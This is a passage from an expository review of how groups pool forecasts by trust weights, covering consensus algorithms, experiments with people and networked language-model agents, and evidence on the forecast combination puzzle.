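A case with two owners suggests a reason. Suppose a test point lies among A's data and far from B's. A sees that B's model does poorly there and gives it a trust share of only 0.02. B's nearest cases are at the edge of its data, where A's model does fairly well, so B gives A's model a share of 0.3. With two forecasters, the ratio of A's consensus weight to B's equals B's trust in A divided by A's trust in B, which is 15 to 1 here. Weighting by average trust gives a ratio of less than 2 to 1, because it counts B's poorly informed judgement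 as heavily as A's.

If A's prediction is exactly right and B's is off by 0.5, the difference in squared error is large. The table also shows what happens if B's model has memorised its own training data, so that B gives A only 0.001:

| | A's weight | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| B gives A 0.3, average trust | 0.64 | 0.032 |
| B gives A 0.3, consensus weights | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| B gives A 0.001, average trust | 0.49 | 0.065 |
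| B gives A 0.001, consensus weights | 0.05 | 0.227 |

Iteration thus magnifies differences in trust, including mistaken ones. It was unlikely to do harm in the artificial test, because a linear model with two inputs cannot memorise 200 noisy cases.

Iteration helps when good forecasters are also good judges of forecasters. That is true here, because an owner with data near the test point has both a better model for that point and better cases for testing the other owners' models. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) rely on the same premise to score language models on how well their behaviour fits a written set of values. They have the models judge one another's answers against those values, build a trust matrix from the judgements, and use the solution of w = wT as the scores. They prefer this to average trust because they assume that a model whose behaviour fits the values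 better is also a better judge of whether others' behaviour does. They add that this probably depends on the trait, since kind models may be better at recognising kindness while plainspoken models may be no better at recognising plain speech.

Chang and colleagues report that their method can recover the ranking of models on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, without using the correct answers. This supports using mutual judgements, but iteration may not have been necessary, since average trust might have produced the same order.

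### Five real datasets

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then tried the rule on data on house prices in Boston, the financial risk of companies (E2006), the age of abalone, computer processor activity (cpusmall) and the release years of songs. On each dataset they tested ridge and lasso, which are forms of linear regression that penalise large coefficients, and either a decision tree or a small neural network.

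They compared the consensus with the simple average and with two methods that had extra validation data, as much as one owner's share. Both of these weighted models by inverse squared error. One measured the errors on all the extra data and kept the weights fixed, while the other used only the cases nearest to each test point. The table gives seven of the fifteen comparisons, as the percentage by which each method's mean squared error exceeded that of the consensus:

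| Dataset and models | Simple average | Fixed weights | Local weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, neural networks | 15.2 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| E2006, ridge | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| E2006, neural networks | 14.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| Abalone, lasso | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| Processor activity, ridge | 96.2 | 89.8 | 0.8 |
| Processor activity, decision trees | 4.1 | 3.9 | −1.7 |
| Song years, ridge | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

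The consensus beat the simple average in all fifteen comparisons, but the simple average's error was only about 4 per cent higher at the median. The two largest gaps, 96 and 76 per cent, came from linear models of processor activity, and in the first the consensus roughly halved the error. Decision trees did far better on the same data, with a mean squared error of about 11 under either rule, compared with 59 for the consensus of ridge models. As with the S-shaped curve, local weights seem to have helped most where each model was too simple for the task, though replacing the models would have helped more.

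Fixed weights based on each model's measured accuracy usually did little better than the simple average. Local weights from the extra data came within about 2 per cent of the consensus on every dataset except Boston, where they were 3 to 6 per cent worse. So most of the benefit came from knowing which models were good near the test point, and a single evaluator with suitable data could achieve nearly all of it. The advantage of the consensus is that the owners need no extra data and do not have to hand over their own. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did not include average trust in these tests, so the only evidence for the twentyfold gain from iterating is the artificial example.

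They also deliberately created the differences between models. Before dividing up the training data, they sorted half of it by outcome, so one owner might have mostly cheap houses and another mostly expensive ones. An owner with mostly expensive houses sees higher prices for the same kind of house, which violates their limit theorem's assumption that similar cases have the same distribution of outcomes for every owner. The rule still worked well, which is evidence that it can work when the theorem's assumptions don't fully hold.

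### When the gains shrink

On the abalone data, the consensus's advantage over the simple average grew as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues sorted more of the data before dividing it. When the models instead differed in overall quality because some had unsuitable settings, the consensus almost matched the best single model but did not beat it, since weighting can then do little more than identify that model.

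In the artificial test, the gains shrank as the owners' training data overlapped more, because the models became more alike. They also shrank when each owner's data covered too small an area, because the owners could no longer measure how well the models did elsewhere. Using too many nearby cases to judge the models blurs the differences between regions, and using too few makes trust depend on noise. Between 1 and 10 per cent of an owner's data usually worked well. With 128 abalone models, each owner had about 30 cases and judged the others on two of them, and the method still beat the simple average.

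Weighting cannot help if the models make the same mistakes. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) examines pairs of language models that answer each question 24 times and combine their votes, with the second model's votes counting from 1/24 to 24 times as much as the first's. On its forensic tasks, the errors of some pairs overlapped as much as their accuracies allowed, so the less accurate model was never right where the better one was wrong. Giving the less accurate model more weight therefore could not correct any of the better model's mistakes.

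### How much the result depends on one model

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also propose a way to measure how sensitive the consensus is to the group's membership. It removes each forecaster in turn, rescales the remaining trust so that every row again sums to one, and finds the new consensus. If p₋ᵢ is the consensus without forecaster i, and m is the average of these K results, the standard error is

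√( (K − 1)/K × Σ (p₋ᵢ − m)² ).

In the running example, the full group's consensus is 0.687. It falls to 0.48 without A and rises to 0.734 without B and 0.771 without C. The standard error is about 0.18, mostly because removing A changes the consensus so much. The calculation needs no further forecasts or statements of trust.

In the artificial test, the standard errors were largest at the edges, where only one model had relevant training data, and smaller where several did. A small standard error does not mean that a forecast is accurate, though, because removing one model changes nothing if all the models make the same mistake.

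*VERDICT* (2026) checks steps in reasoning about text and images. Its models score each step without access to one another's scores, and the method then simulates a consensus in which some models are more stubborn than others. Its main output is the dispersion of that consensus, used as a measure of disagreement.

### Trust that changes during training

The models in these tests stayed the same while their predictions moved towards agreement. Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi (2023), in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, instead let the models learn from the group's predictions. Each participant has its own labelled images, and all of them share a set of unlabelled ones. In every round:

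1. Each model assigns class probabilities to the shared images.
2. Each participant calculates its trust in the others and takes a trust-weighted average of all the predictions.
3. It trains its model on its own labels and on this average, then starts the next round with the updated model.

Nobody knows the correct labels of the shared images, so trust depends on agreement, as in Carvalho and Larson's scheme. A participant gives more trust to models whose predictions resemble its own, especially on images where its own model is confident, so it always trusts its own model most.

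Fan and colleagues prove that any set of consensus weights can result from a trust matrix in which every member trusts itself most. Their example has target weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. They start from a symmetric trust matrix in which all members trust themselves most. They then multiply each member's trust in anyone with a lower target weight by the ratio of the lower weight to the higher one, and add the difference to self-trust. The first three members' trust in the fourth falls from 1/6 to 1/18, while the fourth's trust in each of them stays at 1/6. The target weights then satisfy w = wT because w_iT_ij equals w_jT_ji for every pair of members; for example, 0.3 × 1/18 = 0.1 × 1/6.

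A shorter proof has each member put half of its trust in itself and divide the other half among all members, itself included, in proportion to the target weights. Each member's self-trust is then at least one half, and the consensus weights equal the target weights. Both constructions start from the target weights, so neither shows that trust based on agreement will produce good weights.

Fan and colleagues prove that a member gets the lowest consensus weight if every other member trusts it least and it also receives the least trust in total, including its trust in itself. This holds even if the member trusts itself most. The result therefore applies to Martini's three weather forecasters, whereas ranking preservation did not, because each of them ranked itself first. Forecasters A and C both trusted B least, and B received the least trust in total, so B had to get the lowest consensus weight.

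Ten participants classified everyday images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. Other tests used images of skin lesions from six hospitals' datasets. Fan and colleagues repeated each test after giving two participants entirely wrong labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. For the tests with wrong labels, it includes only the participants with good data.

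| | Training alone | Equal trust | Trust set once | Trust updated each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.5 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.8 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Skin lesions | 24.8 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, two with wrong labels | 47.0 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-100, two with wrong labels | 17.1 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Skin lesions, two with wrong labels | 21.7 | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.9 |

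When everyone's data were equally good, equal trust did about as well as the other schemes. With two bad participants, updated trust did 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points better than equal trust. Working together mattered more than how trust was assigned, particularly on the CIFAR images, where even equal trust did 11 to 14 points better than training alone.

When Fan and colleagues gave half of the participants simple linear models, the group did not always reach consensus, although trust weights still outperformed equal trust. A linear model may be unable to reproduce the labels that the others have agreed on, whereas every forecaster in DeGroot's model can adopt the average of the group's forecasts.

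### Weights without a consensus

Other recent work uses unequal weights but pools only once. In *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*, Lanier, Ge and colleagues (2026) study networks of devices that classify images. Each device sets aside some labelled images, tests its neighbours' models on them, and learns how much weight to give each one. Keeping these images out of later training reduces the risk that a device overrates its own model because the model has memorised them.

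In one example, a device with a small model and seven neighbours raised its accuracy from 83.8 to 89.9 per cent. It put most of its weight on two neighbours with larger models and almost none on four others, one of which also had a larger model. Each device keeps its own weights because the images it faces may differ from those its neighbours face. A consensus would lose this advantage because all devices would use the same weights.

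Lanier and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the learned weights can be than the best possible ones. This limit shrinks with the square root of the number of test images and grows only slowly with the number of neighbours. But with eight models, 100 test images and a loss function that treats any probability below 0.1 as 0.1, it allows an excess loss of more than 8, although the loss itself cannot exceed about 2.3. The proof therefore does not guarantee good weights for a device with few images.

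*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) uses known outcomes to train methods for combining language models' forecasts. A small neural network beat the simple average on 62 of 94 items. A second learned method performed about as well, which suggests that a linear combination captures most of the benefit. These results favour unequal weights where past outcomes are available, but the paper does not test weights derived from mutual trust.

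### Simulated worlds for each pooling rule

All these tests take some form of averaging for granted and vary the weights. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, instead vary the rule. They construct simulated worlds that specify how two reports and a yes-or-no outcome arise, so that the correct combined probability is known. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, five of the rules they consider give:

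| Rule | Result | World in which it is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.55 | A question has two equally likely readings, and each report assumes a different one |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.57 | Both sources report log-odds twice as large as their separate evidence justifies |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.63 | Both sources start at 0.5 and have separate evidence |
| Maximum | 0.80 | At least one of two attempts must succeed, and the better one succeeds whenever the worse one does |
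| Probabilistic sum, p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ | 0.86 | At least one of two independent attempts must succeed |

Much of this spread arises because the numbers mean different things. The maximum and the probabilistic sum combine the chances of two different events. For two forecasts of the same event, the relevant range is 0.55 to 0.63.

To measure the cost of a wrong rule, Tammet and colleagues imagine a bettor who puts a share q of their money on the event and the rest against it, at even odds. The bettor's money grows fastest in the long run if q is the true probability p. Using another value costs, on average,

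p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

bits per bet, where one bit is a factor of two in final wealth. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the average costs were:

| World | Simple average | Logarithmic | Multiplicative | Probabilistic sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
| Separate evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.276 |
| Doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.381 |
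| Independent attempts | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Nested attempts | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.087 |

A loss of 0.089 bits per bet leaves the bettor with about 54 per cent as much money after ten bets as someone who used the right rule. In the three worlds with two reports about the same event, the logarithmic pool has the lowest worst-case loss, 0.070 bits. It is therefore a reasonable choice if an organiser considers only these worlds possible, but the losses would change with different reports.

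A simulation can calculate these losses because its designer chose the process that produces the outcomes, but it cannot show which process produced a real group's forecasts. Reports of 0.3 and 0.8 could come from two readings of a question or from separate evidence, and the numbers alone don't show which. Tammet and colleagues say that deciding between such assumptions is an empirical question that may require past outcomes, estimates of how the sources' errors are related, and records of their shared evidence.

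Counting correct yes-or-no answers would not settle it either. For two reports, the simple average, the logarithmic pool and the multiplicative pool all exceed one half exactly when the reports add up to more than 1. The rules therefore lead to the same decisions at that threshold, though not at others. In the world with separate evidence, if the loss from checking for a fault is a fifth of the loss from missing one, using the simple average loses 0.182 more per case than perfect foresight, and using the multiplicative pool loses 0.165 more. With three reports, the rules can lead to different decisions even at one half. For example, forecasts of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.2 have a simple average of 0.48 but a logarithmic pool of 0.56.

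Using the wrong weights can do less harm than using the wrong rule. If the two readings of the question have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the correct weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and equal weights lose 0.022 bits. The correct weights in this world reflect how likely each report is to apply, so a group that set them by skill could get them wrong even if it measured skill perfectly.

Tammet and colleagues also simulate two sources that share one observation and each have one more of their own. Neither the logarithmic nor the multiplicative pool fits this case. They multiply both sources' log-odds by the same number and add the results. This number is 0.5 for the logarithmic pool and 1 for the multiplicative pool. The best value is 0.6, but the loss is still 0.044 bits because the right correction depends on what the sources observed in each round.

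## Experiments with people and language models: do groups average by trust?

An organiser can collect the forecasters' shares of trust, solve w = wT and announce the result. Ranking preservation, the trust bounds and monotonicity in trust are then proven to hold, because nobody has to change their mind. If the group instead talks until it agrees, these properties hold only if its members revise their opinions by averaging and keep their shares of trust fixed. In the running example, averaging requires C to move from 0.3 to 0.72 in one round, which a real forecaster might refuse to do.

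Experiments can test whether people revise their estimates as the model requires, and whether they trust the members who turn out to be accurate. The second question also matters when the consensus is calculated from trust weights, because misplaced trust gives less accurate members too much weight.

### Averaging or reasoning

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, compared averaging with Bayesian reasoning in groups of seven. They recruited 665 villagers in India and 350 university students in Mexico City. The members of each group guessed whether a bag contained mostly yellow or mostly blue balls. Each participant made a first guess after receiving a private signal that was right with probability 5/7. In later rounds they saw their network neighbours' past guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average.

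Participants reported only a colour, so averaging here means following the majority of one's own and one's neighbours' latest guesses. A Bayesian would also work out who could have learned what from whom. If A can see everyone whom B can see, for example, only B's first guess tells A anything new, and A should ignore the later ones. If all participants were Bayesians and knew this about one another, none of the following would happen:

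| Behaviour, as a share of the cases that allow it | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A close-knit group keeps a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Someone reacts to a neighbour who has nothing new to tell them | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| Someone learns which colour most signals favoured, but switches when the majority rule says so | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Someone fails to copy a neighbour who can see more than they can | 82.9% | 54.5% |

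Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent of the villagers and 50 per cent of the students were Bayesians, and that the rest followed the majority. The estimate for the students has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 86 per cent.

Close-knit groups get stuck because a guessed colour doesn't show how confident the guesser is. Suppose four people all see one another, and each also sees one outsider. If all four guess blue and the outsiders guess yellow, each of the four sees four blue guesses, including their own, and one yellow, so they never change. If they exchanged probabilities instead, and gave equal shares of trust to everyone they saw, including themselves, outsiders who stayed certain of yellow would raise the four's probability of yellow from 0.3 to 0.44 and then to 0.55. The experiment could test how people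 update and whether they get stuck, but not the consensus weights, because nobody stated a probability or a share of trust.

Group size may affect which rule people use. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) survey earlier experiments in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* and report that a Bayesian model that allows for mistakes fitted groups of three well, while averaging fitted networks of 40 much better. Bayesian reasoning becomes very hard in a large network, so people may use a simpler rule.

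The results of their own experiment, with networks of 18 people and signals that were right 70 per cent of the time, fitted neither model. Participants whose first guess put them in the local minority stuck to it too often. They also copied better-informed neighbours too rarely. Increasing self-trust in the averaging model did not make it fit. Participants gave way more readily when the majority against them was larger, and copied a neighbour more readily if that neighbour had just changed their own guess. A fixed trust matrix cannot represent trust that depends on how others behave.

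In one network, a gatekeeper was linked to all 17 other participants, nine of whom had no other contact. Agranov and colleagues repeated the games without giving the gatekeeper a private signal, and told everyone about the change. The group did better despite having one signal fewer. In the original games, gatekeepers whose own signal had put them in the minority had often stuck with it, and the change removed over 70 per cent of the resulting errors. The others also became more willing to copy the gatekeeper.

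### Revising numerical estimates

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested the model on numerical estimates in an experiment published in 2017, which Becker (2018) describes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. They asked 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Participants made one estimate alone and then revised it twice, each time after seeing the average of their contacts' estimates. In each group of 40, either everyone had the same number of contacts or one randomly chosen member had far more than the rest. Control groups revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

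| Change from first to third estimate | Equal contacts | One central member | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates (standard deviation) | −43% | −42% | −3% |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | No reliable change | No significant change |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | No reliable change | No significant change |

In the groups with equal contacts, the average individual error also fell by 23 per cent. Some of that gain is automatic, because the average of the members' squared errors equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their estimates. The average squared error therefore falls whenever the estimates move closer together around the same mean.

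The mean also became more accurate. If everyone had the same number of contacts and the same self-trust, the trust matrix would be doubly stochastic and the mean could not move. But people with more accurate first estimates revised them less. Among people equally far from their contacts' average, the correlation between initial error and size of revision was 0.25. When everyone has the same number of contacts, the earlier formula for self-trust gives a member who keeps 80 per cent of their own estimate each round twice the weight of one who keeps 60 per cent. The mean improved most on the tasks where the correlation between initial error and size of revision was strongest.

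A central member pulled the group towards their own first estimate. Across 57 tasks, the gap between that estimate and the group's first mean correlated at 0.92 with the change in the mean. The error of the mean fell by 43 per cent when the pull was towards the truth and rose by 19 per cent when it was away from the truth. The central member could help without being accurate, since if the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central estimate of 120 still pulls the mean in the right direction. This influence is a small-scale version of Golub and Jackson's concern about members whose weight stays large. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses the same distinction between equal and central networks to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether communication helps.

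The median can improve even when the mean doesn't change. Suppose five people estimate the number of sweets in a jar of 100 as 40, 50, 60, 100 and 250. The mean is 100 and the median is 60. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the median rises to 80. With different initial estimates, the same movement could make the median worse. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* is mainly about this dependence on the initial estimates.

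The experiment tested changes in accuracy directly and the consensus weights indirectly, through the direction in which each group moved. Three rounds were too few to test whether groups would fully converge. Participants saw only the average of their contacts' answers, so they could choose how much to trust themselves but not which contact to trust more. The central member had influence because their answers were included in the averages that many participants saw, whether or not anyone would have chosen to trust them.

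### Whether experts trust the right people

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, measured trust between named colleagues. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. After brief introductions, the experts privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer test questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions in their field, discussed the group's answers and answered again.

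Experts' ratings of themselves correlated strongly with the average rating from their peers (0.68 to 0.94), even though some groups consisted mostly of strangers. Most people rated themselves slightly lower than their peers did. This suggests that real groups can come close to the shared ranking that ranking preservation requires, without everyone ranking themselves first.

But the ranking was a poor guide to accuracy. The six correlations between experts' ratings and their accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where a positive value means that better-rated experts were more accurate. None was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that only testing, not peer status, can identify the accurate experts.

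With 20 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so a modest relationship between peer ratings and accuracy could easily have gone undetected in each workshop. Better-rated experts were more accurate in four of the six workshops before discussion and in five after it. Pooling the workshops, with more weight on larger ones, gives a correlation of just under 0.2 in both rounds, a little short of significance. Peer ratings may therefore contain some information, but too little to justify large differences in weight, which make a pool less accurate when its members are about equally skilled.

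In each workshop, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the best-regarded expert's answers before discussion, or more accurate. This comparison favours the group, since discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Among 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, the 18 recommended by other participants did not perform clearly better or worse than those the organisers found in other ways. But a recommendation is a much cruder measure than a rating, and people may recommend colleagues because they are available.

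Becker's participants seem to have used trust better, perhaps because they could trust themselves more on some questions than on others. People may know which of their answers are guesses and which they are sure of, but a reputation covers a whole field. An organiser who wants to use trust would therefore do better to ask about it separately for each question.

### Language models with assigned trust

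With language models, an experimenter can set the trust matrix instead of inferring it from behaviour. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash exchange short messages for 80 rounds. Their released dataset contains 764 such experiments on eight topics, including bitcoin, veganism and remote work.

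An opening prompt assigned each copy, or agent, a position for, against or neutral on the topic. In the main experiments, another prompt in every round told "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.8 and "open-minded" agents to give theirs 0.6. The remaining weight went in equal shares to the agents whose messages they could see. A separate language model scored every message, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

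The agents usually came close to agreement. Across 315 experiments, the standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083, and in the bitcoin experiments it had started at about 0.4. When the prompts described the agents' characters but left out the numerical weights, the final figure was 0.165. The speed also matched the theory. If λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the trust matrix in absolute value, disagreement should halve about every

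ln 2 / (−ln λ)

rounds, or every 3.1 rounds when λ is 0.8. The observed halving times closely followed this curve.

The final opinions did not match the predicted weighted average. The prediction's root mean squared error was 0.32, about four times the disagreement that remained within a typical group. When Yazici and colleagues sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32 per cent of the time, about as often as a random guess.

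We can learn little from that score about which weights would have fitted better. The starting opinions were a random and even mix, so a weighted average of 20 of them usually lies within about 0.1 of neutral, whatever the exact weights. The prediction failed mainly because the groups moved away from neutral.

A further 150 experiments began with a large majority on one side. Groups that started out mostly against bitcoin stayed against it, but groups that started out mostly in favour could turn against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards approval instead. Weighted averaging could produce these results only if the few dissenters had most of the weight when they held the view the model drifts towards on that topic, but not when they held the opposite view.

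### Why the speed can fit when the weights fail

The speed of agreement depends only on the differences between agents, so anything that moves all of them together leaves it unchanged. Suppose that in every round each agent averages as instructed and then moves a share c of the way towards an opinion b, which the underlying model favours on that topic:

new p = (1 − c)Tp + cb.

Subtracting one agent's opinion from another's removes b. In the long run, disagreement shrinks by a factor of (1 − c)λ per round, which is close to λ if c is small. Meanwhile the whole group drifts towards b, and after t rounds the original opinions have a total weight of only (1 − c)ᵗ. With λ = 0.8:

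| Pull towards b per round | Rounds to halve disagreement | Weight of the original opinions after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 2.8 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | Practically 0 |

A pull of 0.05 would be hard to detect from the speed of agreement, but it would almost erase the starting opinions.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found such a pull in groups of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. They fitted several models of opinion change to discussions among agents built on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, then predicted new discussions. Adding a pull towards a common opinion b reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81 to 88 per cent for Llama and by 56 to 66 per cent for Qwen. It helped in every case except Gemma on climate change, where the simpler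 models were already accurate. Adding pulls towards each agent's own starting opinion, or towards like-minded agents, improved the predictions little.

The fitted pull was between 0.17 and 0.37 per time step, and the weight on other agents' opinions never exceeded 0.17. A pull that strong in every round would have made Yazici's groups agree much faster than they did, but the two studies divide time differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. Probine and colleagues also warn that b may partly reflect the prompts and the way they scored opinions.

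Putting beliefs into words can have the same effect. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tracks each agent's belief as a number and measures how far it shifts when the agent expresses it. Groups that should have agreed on 0.50 ended at 0.44, 0.50, 0.01 or 0.15, depending on the language model. Small distortions can add up to shifts this large. If each round lowers everyone's belief by 0.02, twenty rounds lower it by 0.4, and the agents still reach agreement in the expected time. Agents with a lasting attachment to their starting opinions drifted much less.

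He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, report a better fit. The averaging model described the opinions of agents built on Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 well, but those of agents built on Mistral Large poorly. However, they estimated the agents' self-trust from the discussions, whereas Yazici and colleagues fixed the weights in advance. Estimating the weights can hide a group's drift towards b, because the drift looks much like greater trust in the members who started near b.

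All these discussions concerned debated topics, so they could test convergence and final weights but not accuracy. The agents also had no evidence for their opening positions, which a prompt assigned. Forecasters with evidence might keep their views longer. On a question with a known answer, a pull towards b would improve accuracy if b reflected knowledge and reduce it if b reflected prejudice.

### Teams that know whom to trust

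Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four language models tasks with known answers. Each team held four rounds of free discussion and then voted. In one task, the teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck, and only one member of each team was given the reasons behind the coastguard's ranking. The teams' error was 56 per cent higher than that member's. When the researchers told the teams who the expert was, it was 59 per cent higher, so the main problem was not that the teams didn't know who the expert was.

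Naming the expert helped more on five benchmarks of factual, scientific and mathematical questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
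| MATH-500 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report that the teams in the first column fell short of the last column by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent. To match the last column, a team would have to know which member to believe on every question. Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. However, the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking the answers, which nobody can do for a forecast before the event.

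In transcripts of the ranking tasks, non-experts often proposed a compromise between their own ranking and the expert's, which may explain why the expert's knowledge was lost. On two of the three ranking tasks, teams that compromised more did significantly worse, and teams that deferred more did significantly better. The loss also grew with team size. This would happen if members gave everyone similar weight, because the expert's share would fall from about half in a team of two to about an eighth in a team of eight. These tasks used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Much stronger models have since replaced them and may defer more readily.

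The same habit protected the teams from sabotage. When one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to mislead the others, the team's result barely changed.

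## Forecasting records: unequal weights against the simple average

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that the simple average often beats more complicated weighting schemes, both in simulations and on real forecasts. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. It is a puzzle because, in theory, the best weights are at least as accurate as equal weights, which are among the options.

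### Why estimated weights lose

The usual explanation is that nobody knows the best weights. An organiser who uses Bates and Granger's formula has to estimate the size of each forecaster's errors from past questions, whereas the simple average needs no estimates.

Take again two unbiased forecasters whose unrelated errors have typical sizes of 1 and 1.1, so that the better one's best weight is about 0.548. Any other weight w adds

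2.21 × (w − 0.548)²

to the mean squared error, so equal weights add about 0.005. Now suppose the organiser estimates w from both forecasters' squared errors on 20 past questions. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate typically misses the best weight by about 0.11. This adds 0.026 on average, five times as much as equal weights add. The organiser would need about 110 past questions just to match the simple average, and a quarterly survey takes 27 years to ask that many.

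Estimated weights do better than equal weights when forecasters differ more in skill. With error sizes of 1 and 2, equal weights add 0.45 to the expected squared error of the best possible weights, while weights estimated from 20 questions add only about 0.03.

Accounting for correlations between errors makes the weights harder to estimate, since twenty forecasters have 190 pairwise correlations. According to the review, methods that ignore these correlations have done better than methods that estimate them. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that the estimated best weights are often further from the true best weights than equal weights are. Weights that suited the past may also stop working when the economy or the forecasters change.

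For forecasts from statistical models, *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation. The models themselves are estimated from limited data, and the resulting randomness can hide even large differences due to the weights. This could explain why many comparisons find no significant difference between weighting schemes, but not why some unequal weights do much worse than the simple average.

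### Sales and economic forecasts

In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared several sources of weights on two sets of records. The first came from a competition to forecast daily sales at Walmart over 28 days. They set the weights on the first 21 days and tested them on the last seven. The second was the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists forecast the American economy every quarter. They tested the weights on this survey from 2000 to mid-2025, basing them on the preceding 16 quarters.

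The table shows how much each method reduced the error compared with the simple average. A minus sign means the error grew. The sales figures are for the top 15 teams, and the economic figures are averages across forecasts for the current and next quarters.

| Source of weights | Walmart sales | GDP growth | Change in unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on past outcomes | −166% | −72% | −67% | −43% |
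| Inverse squared error | 1.0% | −0.3% | 4.2% | −3.7% |
| Past errors with a common correlation | 2.3% | −0.5% | −0.4% | −2.2% |
| Past errors and current forecasts | 4.5% | 4.1% | 5.7% | 2.5% |

The regression had to estimate 15 weights from 21 days of sales, and the weights could be negative or very large. Weighting by inverse squared error, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues do, improved the sales forecasts a little but gave mixed results for the economic forecasts. Economists join and leave the survey, so their records are often short.

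The last row is Su and colleagues' own method. In its simplest version, it chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise

Σ w_i²(p_i − p̄)² + λ Σ (w_i − s_i)²,

where p̄ is the mean of the current forecasts and s_i is the weight that forecaster i's past errors suggest. The first term takes weight away from forecasts far from the mean, much as similarity schemes do. The second keeps the weights close to s_i, and λ sets the balance between the two. The reported results average six versions of the method. Its advantage over the simple average was statistically significant for sales, unemployment and inflation, but not quite for GDP growth.

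Every method takes a weighted sum of the forecasts, so this test compares ways of choosing the weights. In other recent tests of this kind, unequal weights helped by different amounts. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two forecasting models, and it beat their simple average in only about 49 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The network in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* beat the simple average on about two thirds of items.

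*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) provides a counterexample to the puzzle. It combined seasonal weather forecasts with shorter-range ones and found that fixed equal weights did worse than most other methods. The two sources have different forecast horizons, so there is less reason to expect them to be equally good.

*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* finds that for growth and inflation, most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first five to ten economists. A model in which every pair of forecasters has equally correlated errors fits this pattern almost perfectly. But the paper proves that the model would fit under very weak conditions, so the fit is not evidence that economists are interchangeable or that equal weights are best.

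### Weights from test questions

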